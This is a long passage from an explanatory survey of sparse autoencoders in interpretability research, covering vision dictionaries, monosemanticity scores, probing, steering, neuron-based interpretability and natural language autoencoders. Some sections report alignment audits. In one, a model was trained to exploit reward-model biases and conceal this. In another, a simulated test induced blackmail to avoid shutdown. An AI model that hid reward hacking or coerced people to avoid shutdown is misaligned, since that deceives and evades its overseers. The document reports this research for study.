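The atoms evidently separate the bird from its surroundings well enough for a person to correct the classifier. Because this classifier takes the code directly as input, the result does not show that CLIP itself uses the atoms.

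In LLaVA, the effect appears in the generated text. Pach and colleagues gave it a blank white image and asked for a short love poem while raising the activation of an atom for pencils. As they raised it, the poem first mentioned attributes of pencils and then became entirely about pencils. Setting the activations of the atoms for knives and laptops to negative values removed those objects from descriptions of photographs, but LLaVA still mentioned the strawberries and the pencil holder.

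They also tested 1,000 atoms by fixing each at a strength of 100 and asking LLaVA to say in one word what the white image showed. The average similarity between LLaVA's answer and the atom's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. This increase is about half the gap between random pairs of image and class name, which average 0.185, and correct pairs, which average 0.283. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to Stable Diffusion, where the atoms steer the generated picture instead of a description.

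### A monosemanticity score for images

Pach and colleagues also proposed a way to score vision atoms without describing them. The idea is that an atom with one meaning should be active on images that resemble each other. Their monosemanticity score is

MS = Σ a_i a_j s_ij / Σ a_i a_j

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. Here a_i is the atom's strength on image i, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The similarity s_ij is the cosine similarity between the vectors that a separate image encoder gives to images i and j.

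Suppose an atom has strengths of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 on three pictures and 0 on a fourth. The first two pictures have a similarity of 0.9, the first and third 0.6, and the second and third 0.5. These pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and pairs with the fourth picture have a weight of zero. The score is (0.72 + 0.30 + 0.20) / 1.7, or about 0.72.

Benson and colleagues report that the released code uses this formula. The version printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of their total weight, which gives 1.22 / 6, or 0.20, in the example. With 96 more pictures on which the atom is inactive, the printed version falls to 0.0002, while the code's version stays at 0.72. Anyone comparing scores between papers therefore needs to know which formula each one used.

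In the first version of Pach and colleagues' paper, CLIP's original neurons at layer 11 scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Atoms scored between 0.41 and 0.80 in a dictionary with no more atoms than neurons, and between 0.20 and 1.00 in one 64 times larger. The highest scores are weak evidence because an atom active on only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. The largest dictionary has more atoms than the 50,000 test images, and an average atom is active on only about 15 of them.

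The distribution over all atoms is more informative. In the last layer, about 90% of the atoms in a dictionary without expansion scored higher than the original neurons. Scores rose until the expansion factor reached 4 and then fell, and the widest dictionaries scored lower overall than those without expansion. As in language models, Matryoshka autoencoders scored higher but explained 2 or 3 percentage points less of the variance.

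The score depends heavily on the image encoder used to compute the similarities. An atom that is equally active on every image scores the average similarity of all pairs, so scores should be compared with this average rather than with zero. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that scores are inflated when the encoder's vectors all point in similar directions. The best original neurons in the last layers score about 0.50 in the earlier version of Pach and colleagues' paper but 0.01 in the later version, which a change of encoder would explain.

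Sparsity alone also raises the score. Benson and colleagues trained a control whose decoder kept its random directions, like the frozen decoders that Korznikov and colleagues used on language models. For AlphaEarth, an equally active atom would score 0.26, the control averaged 0.44, and the trained dictionaries averaged 0.46 to 0.47. The control achieved 83% to 87% of the improvement without learning any directions. For Tessera, it achieved about 65%. Training helps, but comparing the dictionaries with neurons makes the benefit look much larger than it is.

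### Replacing text with captions and maps

The usual automated interpretability score requires text, so vision researchers have to translate images into words first. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid and had LLaVA describe the textures, shapes and colours in each cell. They otherwise followed Cunningham and colleagues' method, using five top images to write each feature's description and ten other images, half of them random, to test it.

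Shuffling the captions lowered the average score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry relevant information. A study with 16 people found a correlation of 0.62 between their scores and the language model's. However, it covered only two atoms and 14 usable images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. A low score is still ambiguous because the captions may omit the detail the atom responds to.

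Chiaburu and colleagues then compared this score with several others, using dictionaries of 12,288 atoms for DINOv2, SigLIP (a model similar to CLIP) and a standard vision transformer. They found that the caption-based score and the monosemanticity score did not correlate, and conclude that no single measure is enough. The averages over their nine combinations of model and image collection suggest a simpler reason for part of this:

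| Autoencoder | Active atoms per patch | Monosemanticity score | Caption-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a weak L1 penalty | About 6,100 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | About 2,400 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

They used the printed formula, which gives higher scores to atoms that are active on more images. In all nine combinations, the monosemanticity score therefore drops as the number of active atoms drops, but the autoencoder with the fewest active atoms has the best caption-based score on average. They attribute the low monosemanticity scores to training on patches, but the formula probably accounts for much of the difference from Pach and colleagues' results.

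The ReLU and TopK dictionaries are also unusual in that each code has several times more active atoms than the activation vector has dimensions (384 or 768). Unsurprisingly, they reconstruct well and are hard to interpret. Apart from the matching pursuit results, the experiment provides little evidence about dictionaries with an L0 of 20 or 100.

Captions would be of little use for a single 10-metre square of land, so Benson and colleagues compared atoms with published maps of forests, water, crops and other categories, which they combined into 20 groups. The original dimensions of AlphaEarth's vectors matched a median of 12 groups each, while 88% of the atoms in a Matryoshka dictionary matched at most one. This is weak evidence that the atoms are more specific, because 80% of them matched no group at all, and 89% of the random directions used as a control also matched at most one.

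An atom had to be active on at least 30% of a category's squares to count as a match, but an average atom is active on only 1.6% of all squares, so it is unlikely to match several categories, whatever it represents. The best original dimensions detected categories better than the best atoms, with an average score of 0.84 against 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. This resembles the language results in which simple classifiers detect concepts better than single atoms.

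Learning the directions mattered most for reconstruction. With 16 active atoms, BatchTopK explained 97% of the variance in AlphaEarth's vectors, compared with 78% for random directions and 70% for the first 16 principal components. But the atoms that contribute most to the code mainly encode where on Earth a square is. Forest, for example, has separate atoms in the wet tropics and the far north, which could represent types of vegetation or just regions.

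Other measures used for language models also need substitutes. DINOv2 does not predict a next token, so there is no prediction loss to recover. The nearest equivalent is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the code instead of the original vector. With Rao and colleagues' dictionary for a CLIP vision transformer, this accuracy was 79.5% on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for the original vectors. The code therefore keeps nearly all the information the classifier needs to distinguish the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but it could still lose information that those labels do not test. The first-letter test for absorption has no direct counterpart in images, although an atom for "dog" that stays inactive on one breed would have the same fault.

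### Making runs and models agree

Language dictionaries vary across random seeds, and vision dictionaries are also unstable. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared five dictionary learning methods on four vision models at five levels of sparsity, and found that small changes to the data could change a sparse autoencoder's atoms considerably. Classical methods were more stable but reconstructed activations less accurately.

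Their remedy is to keep the atoms close to the data. An ordinary atom can point anywhere, but an archetypal atom must be a weighted average of real activation vectors:

d_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j, with every w_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_ij = 1

Here a_j are activation vectors from the data, and training learns the weights w_ij. If the only two vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), an atom could be (0.7, 0.3) but not (1, −1). The constraint applies only to the decoder, so it works with TopK, JumpReLU and other encoders. It limits the directions training can settle on, so separate runs learn more similar dictionaries. However, an average of real vectors can still mix an object with its usual background.

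Comparing different models is harder. Stevens and colleagues had to search DINOv2's dictionary by hand for counterparts to CLIP's atoms. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) avoids this search by training one code for several models. An encoder turns one model's activations for an image into a code, and a separate decoder for each model reconstructs that model's activations from the same code. Each atom then has one set of strengths and a direction in every model, so its top images are directly comparable. The objective favours concepts that several models share, so the method is less suited to finding concepts peculiar to one model.

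*Into the Rabbit Hull* questions whether single directions are the right units for DINOv2. Its dictionary contains pairs of atoms that point in opposite directions and together form one axis, because an atom's strength cannot be negative. The paper proposes that a patch's vector is a sum of several mixtures, each of a few landmarks, such as rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. This would fit how attention works, since each head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds these outputs. A concept would then be a region around a landmark, and a dictionary might need several atoms to mark that region's boundaries.

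## Deciding whether to use a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes time to train and check, and simpler methods can do many of the same jobs. A classifier trained on labelled examples can detect a known concept, and a sentence added to the prompt can often change what a model writes. A fair evaluation therefore compares the sparse autoencoder with the best simple method for each task.

### Detecting a known concept

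The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector and learns the weights from labelled examples. A probe can also take the autoencoder's code as input. If each atom stood for one concept, the probe would need only a few atoms, so it should learn from fewer examples and pick up fewer accidental patterns.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. They used the last token's activation vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and Google's published dictionaries, with about 16,000 to a million atoms. They built each dictionary probe in four steps:

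1. Compute the code for the last token of every training text.
2. For each atom, compare its average strength on the "yes" texts with its average on the "no" texts.
3. Keep the 16 or 128 atoms with the largest differences.
4. Train a logistic regression on the strengths of those atoms.

The baselines were five kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, trained on the raw activation vectors. The metric was AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

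Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether dictionary probes help a researcher who picks a method using only validation data. They simulated this choice with and without dictionary probes among the options, then compared the results on fresh test data. Reporting the best test score across many dictionaries instead would have favored whichever method had the most versions. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the simulated researcher picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 questions, and having that option slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can lower the score because a probe sometimes does best on validation data by luck.

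Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary probes gave no meaningful average improvement when labels were scarce or poor, where they might be expected to help. This held at every setting tested, with as few as two training examples, one class as rare as 5%, or up to half of the labels flipped. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, plain logistic regression often generalised better.

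One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The eight atoms that best separated the classes included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the atom that a language model ranked most relevant raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on a second. A third task seemed to need all eight atoms. Irrelevant atoms therefore explain only part of the weakness.

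An advantage of a dictionary probe is that a person can see what it relies on by reading the labels of its atoms. Kantamneni and colleagues at first found this useful for spotting accidental patterns and mislabelled data, but then got similar results from simple methods without a dictionary. The same happened with probes that read several tokens instead of one.

These results agree with the first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues, in which atoms never matched a classifier trained on labelled words. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks in 2025. The team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that December that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly. A linear probe is the better first choice for a known concept with even a modest set of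 labels.

### Steering what a model writes

Steering changes a model's output by adding a multiple of some direction to its activation vectors as it runs. The direction can be an atom. It can also come from labelled texts, and the simplest recipe is the difference in means:

w = (average activation vector with the concept) − (average without it)

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods with ordinary prompting and fine-tuning. The concepts came from the labels of Google's published atoms, with 500 for each of two layers in the chat models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For the methods that learn from labels, a language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half of them containing the concept.

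For each concept, they steered the model's answers to ten everyday instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which one low rating can pull down sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. Claude would therefore score badly if it answered an unrelated question by describing itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, because it would not have followed the instruction.

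In *AxBench*, prompting steered models best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that edit activations, only ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering, came close. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference in means at both steering and detecting concepts, even though the concepts came from the dictionaries' own labels. But those labels describe the text that activates an atom, and *AxBench* tests the atom and its label together, so an atom can fail either because it has little effect on the output or because its label is wrong.

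*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that much of the problem was how the atoms were labelled and chosen. When labelled data was used to select and relabel the atoms, sparse autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. So the dictionaries contained useful directions that users could not find from the published labels. But this fix needs labelled data, which removes one of the main reasons to prefer a dictionary over the difference in means. The paper also found that, contrary to earlier research, a low L0 may not be crucial for steering.

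In May 2026, Anthropic published a small study of why the choice is hard. It used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but has atoms that write to several later layers. When asked for the colour of grass in one word, a Claude model activated two atoms that both seemed to represent green. The two had similar top examples and raised the probability of similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

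The difference became clear from the later atoms each one connected to. The effective atom led to atoms for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green". The other led to atoms for the digits of colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about green's code from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar atoms, with only one atom in each group having a steering effect on a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that the right atom always came first, and a random order would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 with top examples alone and 0.355 when it also had the output words and the connections to later atoms. Even the better rankings were often wrong, so it is safer to steer with several candidates and compare the results than to trust a label.

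### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Training a probe requires choosing a concept first, whereas a sparse autoencoder's dictionary offers thousands of candidate concepts that nobody had to name in advance. The dictionary's faults also matter less when it is used to find candidates. An atom that misses half the examples of its concept is a bad detector, but it can still suggest a good hypothesis, which a researcher can then test in some other way.

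One such use is "diffing", in which a researcher compares two collections of text run through a model, or two versions of a model, by reading the labels of the atoms whose activity differs most. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list this among the applications of dictionaries and cite work by Jiang and colleagues and by Minder and colleagues. Kantamneni and colleagues point to two other promising cases, one in which atoms helped to find and remove bias in a classifier, and another in which atoms helped to identify unwanted features in a model trained to predict human preferences. They caution that each of these studies examines a single example, with baselines of varying rigour.

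Auditing a model for hidden behaviour is a hard test of discovery. In a game Anthropic has used several times, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An auditor wins by discovering that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in the reward model.

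In earlier rounds of the auditing game, AI agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the fabricated documents, but failed with one trained without them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with a sparse autoencoder trained on generic text, but it did not reliably help the agents. They found atoms for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected these habits.

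This is consistent with the London boroughs example from Claude 3 Sonnet, since a concept needs to be common enough in the training data to get its own atom. It also limits the argument for using sparse autoencoders for discovery. If the dictionary's training data must contain the incriminating documents, searching the documents may be easier. Agents that could search only the pretraining texts found the Oxford study almost immediately once they searched for "reward model".

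A dictionary is more convincing as one step in an investigation. Anthropic describes a simulated test in which an AI system could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognised the setup and refused. Several atoms seemed to represent desperation, but only one was connected to later atoms for acting on it rather than just discussing it. Raising that atom's activation made the model blackmail, while raising the others had no effect.

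### Neurons as an alternative to atoms

The comparisons so far take for granted that neurons are too confusing to use. Several groups challenged that assumption in 2026.

Arora and colleagues asked how many units are needed to account for a simple behaviour. They used subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B: after "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on that preference, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average values. Faithfulness is the share of the preference that survives:

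faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. If m is 5 in the full model, 1 with every unit fixed at its average, and 4.6 with only the chosen units running, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.9. A second measure shows whether fixing only the chosen units removes the model's preference for the right verb.

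About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, making these circuits as sparse as those built from dictionary atoms. Arora and colleagues attribute the neurons' poor results in earlier work to two choices. Researchers had measured the MLP layer's output, where the axes have no special role, instead of the neurons' own activations. That choice alone made circuits about 100 times larger. They had also ranked units with integrated gradients, which averages effects over several intermediate inputs and is noisy in deep models. Switching to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when tracing effects backwards, eliminated the remaining difference.

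Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error, and researchers can track them through a model's training without fitting a new dictionary at each stage. However, the main experiment used short sentences with fixed patterns. It shows that a small number of neurons is enough, but not that a person can describe each one.

Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped introduce the idea of superposition, made the bolder claim in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers first described the problem, and that flaws in the architecture made its late layers hard to read. When he applied later architectural improvements without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

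Cammarata also reinterprets the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he now thinks it detects a V shape, because it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes suppress it. He thinks most neurons that look polysemantic started with one meaning and expanded to related ones. For example, a language-model neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

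Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Neurons in current models can have negative as well as positive activations, and he counts each sign as a separate pole. He calls the audit preliminary and notes that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds.

The image evidence is strongest for the late layers that Cammarata retrained. It does not explain the extra curve detectors that Gorton found in the early layers using dictionaries. However, Bricken and colleagues had already shown that training can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition, so such neurons were never good proof of superposition.

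In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supplied more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

- **Weak activations matter little.** Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.
- **Most neurons have one dominant role.** The researchers traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these pathways into "modes". The majority of neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
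- **Short descriptions predict activity.** Given a description, a language model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a removed neuron with activity predicted from its description undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

The 73% is more persuasive than the 95% because random text is an easy contrast, as it was for automated scores of atoms. The test behind the 73% is also close to the combined test of fidelity and interpretability that Bricken and colleagues proposed for atoms. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

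A third approach judges a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, although its inputs look unrelated and an automated description of them does not mention John.

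They read these outputs with the J-lens, a linear map from a layer's activations to concepts. According to Anthropic, the map is an average, over many token positions, of how small changes in the activations affect what follows. Some positions are noisy enough to make the average less accurate, so the 1% figure also depends on how well the lens works.

### Why "one main job" is a weaker claim than "monosemantic"

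The 2023 standard required a monosemantic unit to respond to only one kind of input at all activation strengths, and the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' study scored zero on it. The 2026 studies relax this standard. Cammarata gives most weight to strong activations and accepts responses to related inputs. Shone and Dunlap count concepts in the output, so their neuron for "John" passes even though its inputs have little in common.

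Counting poles instead of neurons also affects the percentage. If 90% of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Even those neurons could have two jobs in total, one for each sign. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and many atoms would also fail a strict standard. For instance, the Arabic-script atom's weakest activations were mostly on other text. But the 2026 percentages and the 2023 ratings measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

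The blogger thezvi makes a similar point in *I Can See Everything* about the apparent jump from 1.7% of neurons, the figure from Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI, to 90%. A better comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, which the 2023 project studied, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Since the model has not changed, the increase must come from better tools, looser definitions or both.

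Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK reports that he thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that one can understand much of what a neuron does and still miss a role it plays only in combination with others. The same worry applies to dictionary atoms, and a dictionary also adds reconstruction error.

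Neurons also cannot replace dictionaries in the residual stream, which has no neurons and whose axes have no special role in the architecture. Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream, but attention and the token embeddings contribute too. Interpreting the sum requires directions from another source, such as a dictionary, a probe or a lens.

In MLP layers, neurons are a serious alternative to a sparse autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their top examples, descriptions and outputs. At spotting harmful text, these neurons beat searches by keyword or by similarity but usually fell short of classifiers that had learned from labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. Each neuron keeps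 its position during fine-tuning, so an auditor can compare it directly with the same neuron in the original model.

### Natural language autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, someone still has to work out what each atom means. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turns an activation vector directly into a paragraph of text. One copy of the language model receives the vector in place of a word and writes a description of it. A second, shortened copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction:

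loss = ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is the text written for the vector h and R is the second copy

Both copies first train on summaries written by Claude, which brings the explained variance to 30% or 40%. Further training raises it to 60–80%. The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have learned a code that only they could decode. But paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the explained variance only slightly, which suggests that the information is mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

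Researchers have already used the method to diagnose a practical problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the method's descriptions long before it appeared in the answer, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question but not the reply.

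In the auditing game, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the new tool found the hidden motive only 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The new method had an advantage because its two copies started from the weights of the model under investigation, which had already learned about the Oxford study. An auditor would have that advantage in practice too.

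The descriptions also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. They therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses and test them with other methods. In one case, Claude reported 491 as the answer to a sum although a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer. A trace through dictionary atoms confirmed this, showing that atoms for "ends with 91" were active on the original question.

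The method also requires a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens for every vector. Anthropic considers this impractical for long transcripts or large-scale monitoring. A sparse autoencoder can process millions of vectors in minutes.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, the team had turned to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's practical reasons are that newer models do more reasoning that never appears in their written output and that more incidents of unwanted behaviour need explaining.

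Google DeepMind had changed course a year earlier, so two of the groups that did most to develop sparse autoencoders no longer put complete decomposition first. This shift in priorities doesn't test how well the tool works, and Anthropic's researchers still use dictionaries to check other methods.

### From task to tool

| Task | Start with | Reason to add a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a known concept, with labels | A linear probe | To see which concepts the probe may rely on |
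| Detect a known concept, without labels | Labelled neurons or atoms, tested on a few examples | The concept is easier to find in the residual stream |
| Change what a model writes | A prompt, then fine-tuning or the difference in means | To try several specific directions on the same behaviour |
| Trace a behaviour through MLP layers | Neurons | To include the residual stream or attention |
| Compare large text collections or two models | A dictionary, with a simple baseline beside it | |
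| Explain a few puzzling transcripts | A natural language autoencoder, if one exists for the model | To check its claims independently |

If a published dictionary already covers the right model and layer, trying it takes little effort. Training a new one makes most sense when the activations come from a residual stream, there is a lot of text to examine, and there is no list of concepts to look for. The training data should include the kind of text under investigation, because a dictionary trained on generic text may have no atom for the concept that matters to the investigation.
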